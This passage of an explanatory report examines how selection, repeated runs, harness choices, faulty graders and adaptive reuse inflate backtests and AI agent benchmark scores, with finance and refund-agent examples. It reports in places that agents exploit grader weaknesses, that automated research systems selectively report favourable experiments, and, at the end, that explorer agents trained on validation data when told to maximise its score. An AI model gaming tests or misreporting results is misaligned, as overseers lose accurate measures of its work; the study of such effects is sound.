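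The financial crisis of 2008–09 could have distorted this comparison. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the researchers therefore repeated it using only the three years before and after each launch, and the median fall was still 62%. It also reports that the most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more than the simplest. This also points to selection, because a strategy with more settings has more versions to try. LeCompte notes that markets may also have adapted to the strategies.

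A later study by Suhonen and Lennkh covers 349 live strategies between 2008 and 2017. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 and an excess return of 0.80% a year for them. These figures imply a standard deviation of less than 1%, which is far too low for a typical single strategy. The ratio probably describes all the strategies held together, with many of their gains and losses cancelling out, so it isn't comparable with the median of 0.31.

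### Published predictors of stock returns

Economists have also tracked published factors, which many of them call predictors, such as company size. To test one, a researcher usually simulates buying the stocks it ranks highest and selling short those it ranks lowest (borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less). The long-short return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

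Each published predictor of stock returns has two known dates, the end of the original data and the publication of the paper. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used these dates to separate two causes of declining returns. The return should drop as soon as the original data end if luck and selection had inflated the result, but mostly after publication if investors read the paper and trade on it.

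McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. The average long-short return was 0.58% a month in the original samples, 0.40% between the end of those samples and publication, and 0.26% after publication. Compared with each predictor's own average in its original sample, returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that statistical bias could explain, because some traders hear about a finding before it appears in a journal. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who learned of the finding. Several other results support this:

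- The decline after publication was still 53% when they removed everything that affected all predictors in the same month.
- After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short selling shifted towards the ones that the predictor ranked lowest.
- Returns held up better where the stocks were hard to trade or risky to bet on, which would discourage other investors.

The exact split is uncertain. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the declines were only 10% and 35%. The 26% estimate also has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, because the period between the end of the data and publication averages less than five years. Statistical bias could plausibly account for between almost none and 46% of the original return.

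### The dispute over false findings

Harvey and colleagues based their claim that most findings are probably false on 296 published factors that had passed the usual significance test. They classed 158 of these as likely false discoveries under Bonferroni's correction for multiple tests, and between 80 and 142 under three other corrections.

Hou, Xue and Zhang added a second challenge in 2020 when they re-tested 452 published predictors, also called anomalies. They used a uniform method that gave little weight to very small companies, and found that 65% of the predictors failed the usual test. With a stricter threshold to account for multiple testing, 82% failed. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), a paper on selecting trading strategies, cites these figures as evidence that failure is the most common outcome in the field.

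Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, started from the 35% that had passed and changed the method one step at a time:

| Change | Share of predictors that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer data, 15 more predictors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Exclude predictors that the original papers did not find significant | 61.3% |
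| Test alpha instead of the raw return | 82.4% |
| Add a standard correction for multiple tests | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian correction instead | 82.4% |
| Extend the data to 93 countries | 82.4% |

Alpha is the part of a return that exposure to the overall market does not explain. For example, a strategy that buys calm stocks and sells volatile ones short tends to lose when the market rises, so its raw return may be close to zero even if its alpha is positive.

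The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every alpha is zero and moves away from that as evidence builds up. It also pools evidence, so a predictor gains support if similar predictors work or if it works in other countries. Many related findings can therefore make each one more credible, whereas Bonferroni's correction sets a stricter significance threshold with every extra test.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from how the researchers built the portfolios and which return they tested, and much less comes from how they handled multiple tests. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what it means for a predictor to work. A sceptic might also note that Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar techniques, according to the paper's disclosure.

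In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) object that Hou, Xue and Zhang counted many strategies as failures even though the original papers had never clearly shown that they worked. By their count, the original papers had shown clear significance for only about 26% of the 452 strategies. When they rebuilt 207 predictors using the original methods, the t-statistics closely matched the published ones.

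This match rules out widespread mistakes by the original researchers, but it is weak evidence about selection, since a lucky result will reappear whenever someone repeats the same calculation on the same data. To estimate selection, Chen and Zimmermann examined the spread of the t-statistics. Each t-statistic is a true value plus noise with a variance of 1. If every predictor were worthless, nearly all the published values would lie just above 2, the usual cut-off. But 74 of the 207 were above 4, a level that a worthless predictor reaches about once in 16,000 attempts.

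To reproduce this pattern, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 3, or a variance of 9. Noise adds a variance of 1, which is a tenth of the total, so the average published result is about 10% too high. Three research teams using different, more elaborate models estimated that it is 10% to 15% too high. One of those models is Harvey and colleagues' own, which also implies that only 6.3% of published predictors are false.

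These models require a guess about the results that researchers never published. Chen avoids the guess by using a computer search of 29,000 accounting ratios, none chosen on the basis of theory. About 33% had a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction, compared with the 5% expected from luck alone. At most 5/33, or 15%, of those apparent successes can therefore be due to luck. If economists choose ideas at least as well as a blind search does, the same limit applies to published findings.

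### Why the experts still disagree about the decline

Long after publication, the predictors' returns are about 50% below their original level. Chen and Zimmermann attribute roughly 12 percentage points of this decline to selection and the other 38 to real changes in what the predictors earn. Their main evidence is the timing of the decline. One month's return barely predicts the return three months later, so a lucky streak should end within months of the end of the original sample. Instead, the average return was down by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten.

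Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found more signs of overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published strategies and found that, among those that worked in the original data, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in this loss between strategies, with newer strategies losing more. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%: the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, and how much the backtest depended on a few stocks or observations. Measures of how easily other investors could trade the strategy added almost no explanatory power.

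The year of publication fits either explanation, since computers have made it easier both to search for patterns and to trade on them. The rest of the result is compatible with Chen and Zimmermann's, because Falck and colleagues explain why some strategies fell further than others, while Chen and Zimmermann explain the average fall. If rival traders had cut every strategy's return by the same proportion, their trading would have contributed heavily to the average fall but would not explain any of the differences.

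Returns from before the original sample periods are also about 50% lower, and researchers disagree just as much about why. Traders acting on the papers could not have caused this difference, because the papers had not been written yet. Linnainmaa and Roberts studied this earlier period and concluded that most anomalies based on accounting data are probably products of data snooping, another name for selection. Chen and Zimmermann think that markets worked differently then. The returns alone are consistent with both explanations.

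How much publication itself matters is also uncertain. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, took the ratios with t-statistics above 2 from the 29,000 and tracked them over later years. These ratios kept about half their returns, as the published predictors did. If ratios that nobody had written about declined as much, publication may not be the main cause. But many of the ratios resembled published predictors, so investors trading on the papers could have eroded the returns of both.

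### What is left after 2005

The latest evidence suggests that even genuine predictors have stopped being useful to most investors. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 predictors and found these median long-short returns per month, before trading costs:

| | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

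The larger stocks are roughly the biggest 3,000, which make up 90% of the market's value. Large investors mostly have to trade these because they can't trade shares of tiny companies in large amounts.

Chen and Welch also checked whether the best survivors were just lucky. Among larger stocks after 2005, the t-statistics had a variance of 1.09, close to the variance of 1 that noise alone would produce. Only about 8% of the differences between predictors therefore reflected real differences in return. Adjusting for this reduced the best predictor's estimated return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. In the original samples, the estimated variance was about 10, so by the same calculation 90% of the differences were real.

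Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real but that investors' trading has since eliminated them. This is consistent with Chen's estimate that most published findings are true, since a finding can be true of the period studied even if trading on it no longer makes money.

Trading costs would remove most of the remaining return. Chen and Welch estimate these costs at about 0.20% a month for a typical predictor, which is more than the median predictor earned after 2005, even with tiny companies included.

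Errors in recorded prices can also make a backtest look better. If a bond's recorded price is too low, the bond looks cheap, and the backtest buys it at a price that no seller offered. In *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026), a strategy that ranks bonds by yield earns 1.20% a month before a correction for price bias and 0.92% after.

### Four causes of a shortfall

A live result can therefore fall short of its backtest for four reasons, each of which leaves different traces in the data.

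| Cause | When the loss appears | Which strategies lose most | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | As soon as the original data end | Those chosen from many trials or dependent on a few observations | Test on similar data that played no part in the choice |
| Changed conditions | When the market changes | Those that relied on the old conditions, whether public or secret | Compare old and new strategies over the same months |
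| Omitted costs | From the first trade | Those that trade often or in stocks with few buyers | Compare the real account with a simulation of the same days |
| Reaction by others | After other traders discover the strategy | Those that are well known and cheap to trade | Compare with similar strategies that remain secret |

Rough arithmetic shows how the causes can combine. McLean and Pontiff's average predictor earned 0.58% a month in its original sample. If selection accounted for 12% of that return, it would explain 0.07 percentage points of the later 58% decline. Changed conditions and reactions by other investors would explain the rest, about 0.27 points. That would leave a return of 0.24% a month, which trading costs of 0.20% would reduce to 0.04%. These figures come from different samples and periods, so the sizes are only approximate. Trading costs are additional to the published declines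 because the academic studies left them out of returns both before and after publication.

Changed market conditions and other traders' reactions to a strategy are the hardest causes to separate. Cheaper trading after 2000 changed the market for everyone and also made it easier for rivals to copy a published strategy. McLean and Pontiff removed month-by-month effects, which takes out changes that affect all predictors equally, but not changes that happen to hurt older, better-known predictors more.

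The retailer in the refund example could separate the causes more easily. If its chosen agent passed 88% of the test tasks but did worse with customers, the developers could write another 200 tasks from the same old tickets and test the same configuration on them. A lower score would suggest that selection had inflated the first one, although a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance. Tasks from this month's tickets would then show the effect of changed conditions. The retailer's own accounts would show the costs that the test omitted, such as staff hours spent on cases the agent hands over. If customers were reacting to the agent, mistaken refunds would rise as they learned, and told one another, which stories get it to grant a refund.

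## How much does selection inflate an agent's benchmark score?

The refund team picked its 88% agent from 40 configurations, so part of that score is probably luck. The calculation used to deflate a Sharpe ratio gives a rough estimate of how much. For agents, the inflation is usually a few percentage points, about as large as the gaps between leading agents on public leaderboards.

### The best of 20 equal agents

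Suppose the developers score 20 configurations on 500 tasks, and each would handle 70% of refund requests correctly in the long run. The standard error of a single score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about 2 percentage points. By the expected-maximum formula for backtests, the best of 20 independent scores averages about 1.9 standard errors above the mean. The winner should score close to 74%, although it is no better than the other 19.

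In practice the scores are correlated, because all 20 configurations are tested on the same 500 tasks, and a sample with many easy requests raises every score. As with similar backtests, a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the winner's expected excess by √(1 − 0.8), or 0.45. This reduces the excess from nearly 4 points to 1.7, so the winner's expected score is about 72%.

A correlation of 0.8 may be too high for agents that attempt each task only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix real problems reported on GitHub. One agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, and another averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Compared with the full standard error for 500 tasks, these deviations imply that two runs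 of the same agent had a correlation of about 0.74 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second. Two different configurations would usually agree less. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score among the 20 refund agents would average 72.7%. Averaging several runs of each task reduces the luck that the agents don't share, and so reduces the inflation.

The effect is larger for the retailer's actual figures of 40 configurations and 200 tasks. If all 40 were equally good, a best score of 88% would suggest a true rate of about 82% if the scores were independent, or about 86% if they had a correlation of 0.8.

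Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner usually owes its place partly to merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that is luck:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the 20 refund agents' true rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the independent measurement errors have the same standard deviation. Then h² is one half. On average, the winner scores about 75.3% and has a true rate of about 72.6%. It is better than the average candidate by about 2.6 points, but its score makes that advantage look about twice as large.

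### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Shared tasks also make it easier to compare two agents, provided the developers compare them task by task. Suppose agent A passes 360 of 500 tasks (72%) and agent B passes 350 (70%), as follows:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 335 | 25 |
| A fails | 15 | 125 |

If the developers treat the two scores as independent, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. But the agents had the same result on 460 tasks, and those tasks don't help show which agent is better. To account for both agents attempting the same tasks, the developers record 1 for each task that only A passed, −1 for each that only B passed and 0 for the rest, then take the average. The average is still 2 points, but its standard error is √(40 − 10²/500) ÷ 500, or 1.3 points. A's lead is still weak evidence that it is better, because if the agents were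 equally good, the 40 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. With several runs per task, the developers would subtract B's pass rate from A's on each task and average those differences in the same way.

Pairing doesn't correct for selection. If A is the best of 20 candidates and B is the existing agent, the difference is inflated in A's favour. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied such comparisons with 11 language models, two automatic methods of searching for better prompts, and exam questions in mathematics and law. They varied how much computation the search could use and tested whether the tuned version beat the default in each of the 176 resulting cases. Reporting the top candidate's score gave the same answer as their reference calculation in only 109 cases. The top score was also too high by an average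 of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method.

These figures probably exaggerate the inflation. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted candidates, and the weights are almost equal at the settings used. Some of the gap is therefore the best candidate's real advantage over a typical one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also allow a narrower estimate. When they repeatedly chose a winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, its average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the top score on all the questions. That difference is small, but it is enough to reverse a close comparison.

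### Where unreported trials come from

A correction needs the number of trials, and agent developers can run many without thinking of them as trials:

- They rewrite the prompt and score it again, or let a program test hundreds of versions.
- They change the harness, for instance by adding a tool or a rule for recovering from errors.
- They repeat a run with a different random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, and keep the better result.
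- They give the agent several attempts at each task and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeds.
- They test several versions of a model and release one.
- They run many benchmarks and report the favourable ones.

Reporting only the most favourable benchmark can create an apparent improvement when there is none. Suppose a new agent is exactly as good as the old one, and the developers compare them on ten benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference. The most favourable benchmark will show a gain of about 2 points on average.

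### Repeated runs and extra attempts

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain by repeating a run. They collected 60,000 attempts from three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the results repeatable, partly because of small numerical differences in how computers process requests. The agent that averaged 34.4% had a best run of 37.0%. A developer who published only that run would have gained 2.6 points, close to the 2.3 that the expected-maximum formula predicts.

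Extra attempts at each task make a much bigger difference. The same agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) cites a similar result from MLE-bench, which tests agents on past data-science competitions. The best agent won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight.

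A score from several attempts is legitimate if the product will also make several attempts and something can pick out the successful one, as a programmer can with a good set of tests. A refund agent would have to pay or refuse the customer before anyone knew which attempt was right, so the retailer should look at the single-attempt score.

An unreliable agent can also have a strong best run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, two models reached 0.80 in their best run of an expense-reimbursement task, but one could not repeat it. Bencsik and colleagues asked four models to build forecasting models from disguised market data, giving each the same ten prompts five times. On seven of the ten prompts, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation in results. Comparing two of those models on one run each would have revealed little about which was better.

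### Harness and hardware

Changing the harness can alter a score far more than luck does. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the researchers' own minimal harness and 34.9% in another team's. A developer who tries several harnesses and reports the best score may have found a real improvement in the harness, but not in the model.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested these combinations on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in the other, so the choice of harness could decide which company appeared to be ahead. One combination of model and harness cost $1,577 to test and another $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Letting models reason longer did not improve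 accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Before this study, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The engineers varied only the available memory and processing power, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes and hardly affected the score. Resources beyond that level let agents succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about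 any lead below 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their setups.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden trials involves chat models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Its operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each chat model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A chat model that leads another by 100 points would be expected to win about 64% of their comparisons, excluding ties.

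Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many models anonymously on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from university laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

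To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated a company testing many variants, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

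LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would spread. Their own simulation, which used real votes, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. They also noted that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation confuses better variants with lucky ones, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

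The operators are right about that distinction, which h² captures in the formula above. However, the overlapping margins don't answer the complaint, because noise becomes bias once a company can keep the higher score and discard the lower. The margin of about ±21 points on the identical copies implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this, which fits the operators' lower figure. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to add 100 points, but it could lift a model past several rivals.

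Votes cast after a model's release don't have this bias, and the operators have come to rely on them. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena (2026) had extended the label to every model that a company tests anonymously and then releases, and the label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes".

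New votes on the winning variant correct its score but don't reveal how many variants lost. The software developer Simon Willison raised this objection to the operators' first public response, arguing that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several variants and shares those results with them privately.

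The Llama 4 model that Meta entered was also different from the one it released to the public, a problem that more votes could not fix. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said that the entered model was customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the public version to the leaderboard. A company that wants an early score on the site must now confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release.

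### Faulty tasks and graders

A benchmark can also give a wrong score because it measures the wrong thing. The retailer's grader, like τ-bench's, might pass an agent that skips a required step, such as verifying the customer's identity. Even if the developers had tried just one configuration, on 5,000 new tasks, the very precise score would still count refunds issued without that step as successes. Correcting for the number of trials can't fix this, because the same error appears in every trial. Agents also sometimes exploit weaknesses in a grader to pass a task without doing it.

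Audits have found many faults in widely used benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including overly specific instructions and overly loose automatic checks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. A faulty benchmark may therefore show which of two agents is better but give a poor estimate of how good either is. That matters to the retailer, which has to decide whether any agent is good enough to handle refunds.

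SWE-bench Verified had similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI staff audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be much lower, because the staff chose tasks that a model had struggled with.

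OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, found roughly 30% of the tasks faulty and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the public tasks were faulty, a model that solved every sound task would still need to pass about a third of the faulty ones to reach 80.3%, so part of that score would come from tasks on which a pass is hard to interpret.

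The harness can also be at fault. Kapoor and colleagues found that an agent included in the official τ-bench software had test tasks among the examples in its prompt, so they discarded its results. They noticed only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the logs. They also point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number, so no adjustment to the success rate would reveal the difference.

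Some benchmark operators now routinely fix these faults. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the operators removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and reset the time and memory limits using Anthropic's method. Developers can now tell from the version number whether they must rerun their agents, only regrade the old runs, or keep their scores. In October 2026, Arena's staff replaced the rules for deciding when an agent had made an error in typing commands. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old rules had counted some correct tests and empty search results as failures.

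### What developers disclose

Papers often omit the information needed to correct their published scores. Bjarnason and colleagues say that many report only a single-attempt success rate, often from one run, and rarely state the number of runs. Cost is one reason for doing so few runs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800, so ten runs would cost about $8,000.

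Terminal-Bench 2.0 does better on this point. Its leaderboard gives results from five attempts per task, and at one point it listed 101 agents built on 23 types of harness. Five attempts show how much an agent's results vary, but not how many prompts its developers tried before submitting it. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, charts every submitted run, but its leaderboard lists only the best-performing combination for each model. Epoch AI also says that some harnesses change how long a model reasons in ways that an outside evaluator can't determine.

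Even a full description of a configuration may not be enough to reproduce it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind an online service without notice, so the same name can refer to different models in different months.

Outsiders need the records of the work as well as the result to detect selective reporting. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two AI systems that run experiments and write research papers, and found that both favoured experiments with good test results when deciding what to report. An automated reviewer that looked for this and other flaws was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, little better than chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

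## Does repeated use of a benchmark lead to overfitting?

The usual corrections for selection work best when developers choose their candidates first and then score them all. In practice, developers look at the scores, change something and test again on the same tasks. This adaptive reuse can, in theory, inflate a score far more than picking the best candidate from a fixed list. Studies of image classifiers and data-science competitions found little of the inflation that the theory allows, but their test sets mostly had thousands of examples, while many agent benchmarks have a few hundred.

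### Why feedback makes the problem worse

Suppose a team fixes k candidates before it sees any results, then scores them all on n tasks. The probability that at least one measured success rate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). As with backtests, the likely size of the worst error therefore grows slowly with k, roughly as √(ln k ÷ n).

This guarantee fails once candidates depend on earlier scores. In *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, Blum and Hardt (2015) show that the error can then grow much faster, with √(k ÷ n). They prove this with an attack that any contestant could carry out. In a contest with 200 yes-or-no questions, for example, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 200 sheets of random answers, learn the score of each, and keep the sheets that got at least half right. The contestant would then answer each question with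 the majority answer among those sheets.

Each of the chosen sheets is right about 53% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined sheet would score about 71%, compared with about 60% for the best single sheet. On new questions, it would score 50%.

The refund team could do something similar in good faith. If it tries 40 prompt changes one at a time and combines those that seem to help, luck from many separate tests may inflate the final score.

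In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who reuses held-out data. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 characteristics that were pure noise. The analyst kept characteristics that seemed to predict the answer in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule was right on over 63% of the held-out examples, but only 50% of fresh ones. Splitting the data repeatedly would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same examples to choose the characteristics and to test the rule.

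### Limiting what each test reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, in which the analyst can access the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the program compares the average score on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are within a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no single example has a noticeable effect on the answers, and the analyst can't tune a candidate to individual examples.

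Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the simulation. In a second simulation, where 20 characteristics were genuinely informative, the analyst still found a good rule. But both simulations used settings that the proof does not cover, and the formal guarantee requires far more data. By the paper's formula, keeping 40 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million held-out tasks, even with a budget of one correction.

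Under the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for leaderboards, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In one version, the margin is one standard error of the difference. Suppose a new refund agent passes 12 tasks that the current best fails, but fails 8 that the current best passes. The standard error is about 4.5 tasks, so the organiser would not announce the net gain of 4. If the split were 13 to 7, the gain of 6 would be large enough to announce.

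Blum and Hardt's Ladder updates a contestant's leaderboard score only when a submission beats their previous best by a clear margin. This can happen only a limited number of times, which limits how much the contestant can learn about the test data. The worst-case error then depends on the logarithm of the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition through the Ladder, the top ten barely changed. They suggest that reuse often does little harm in practice because researchers who use a test set only to check for clear gains are in effect already following the Ladder.

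The Ladder is less dependable for a team with 200 tasks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in it that leads to severe overfitting on small samples.

### The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two labelled image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for both datasets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images than on the original test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

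The pattern across models suggests that these drops have a cause other than overfitting. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but better and generally newer models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, ImageNet scores almost exactly matched the originals. Their comparison can't rule out that the old tests overstated every model's accuracy by the same amount, since that would not change the ranking or these ratios.

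Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final result. Contestants can tune only to the public part, so a higher score on it than on the private part is a sign of overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, including one with over 35,000 submissions, the average difference was within 2 percentage points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Among the top submissions, the public score typically overstated the private score by less than 1 point. More sensitive tests found more discrepancies than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but its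 effect was small.

A team that works hard to raise its public score can overfit more than average. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Higgs boson data competition that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise that score. The team came first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance and a few large gaps.

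Five of the 34 competitions in the 2019 study had unusually large differences, and these exceptions are the most relevant cases for agent benchmarks. One had a non-random split, and another drew its roughly 4,000 examples from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples. Chance alone can produce a large difference in a set that small, so these three cases don't prove that reuse caused it. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

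### Can a short description reproduce the result?

One explanation for these findings is that successful models can be described briefly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) builds on the known result that if k bits are enough to describe a model, its score on N test examples is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a small constant times √(k/N). There are only 2^k descriptions of that length, so a long adaptive search that ends in a model with such a description carries no more risk of overfitting than choosing from a fixed list of 2^k candidates. The description can be short because it is written for a reader who already knows the field.

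Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation on AI agents, which researchers can restart with no memory of earlier work. Their experiment used several copies of Claude Opus:

- An explorer trained models on a task for up to several hundred rounds. After each round it received a score on a validation set, which is held-out data for comparing candidates. Each new best score counted as a checkpoint.
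- A compressor read the explorer's records and described the strategy behind each checkpoint in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
- A reproducer received only this description and the training data, and built a model from them. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

The eight datasets covered income prediction from census records, artificial gene data, sentiment in text, image classification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

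The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With a blank description, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions conveyed useful information. In a separate test on language modelling, performance held up with 16 tokens but dropped sharply with eight.

The 5% margin is generous. A model with 94% accuracy could lose 4.7 points and still pass, which is more than the overfitting in a typical Kaggle competition. The explorer's scores on further unseen data stayed close to its validation scores on all eight datasets, which is better evidence against mild overfitting.

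Bertran and colleagues also restricted the explorer's feedback to a single bit, which indicated whether the new model beat the best so far. On every dataset, these explorers matched or slightly outperformed the ones that saw full scores. The exact scores make the majority-vote attack possible, but they apparently helped the agents little.

### When agents exploit the test

The short-description test should fail if an agent's success depends on details of the validation data. To check this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. They also shrank the validation set for several tasks and added wrong labels for two. The explorers responded by training on the validation data.

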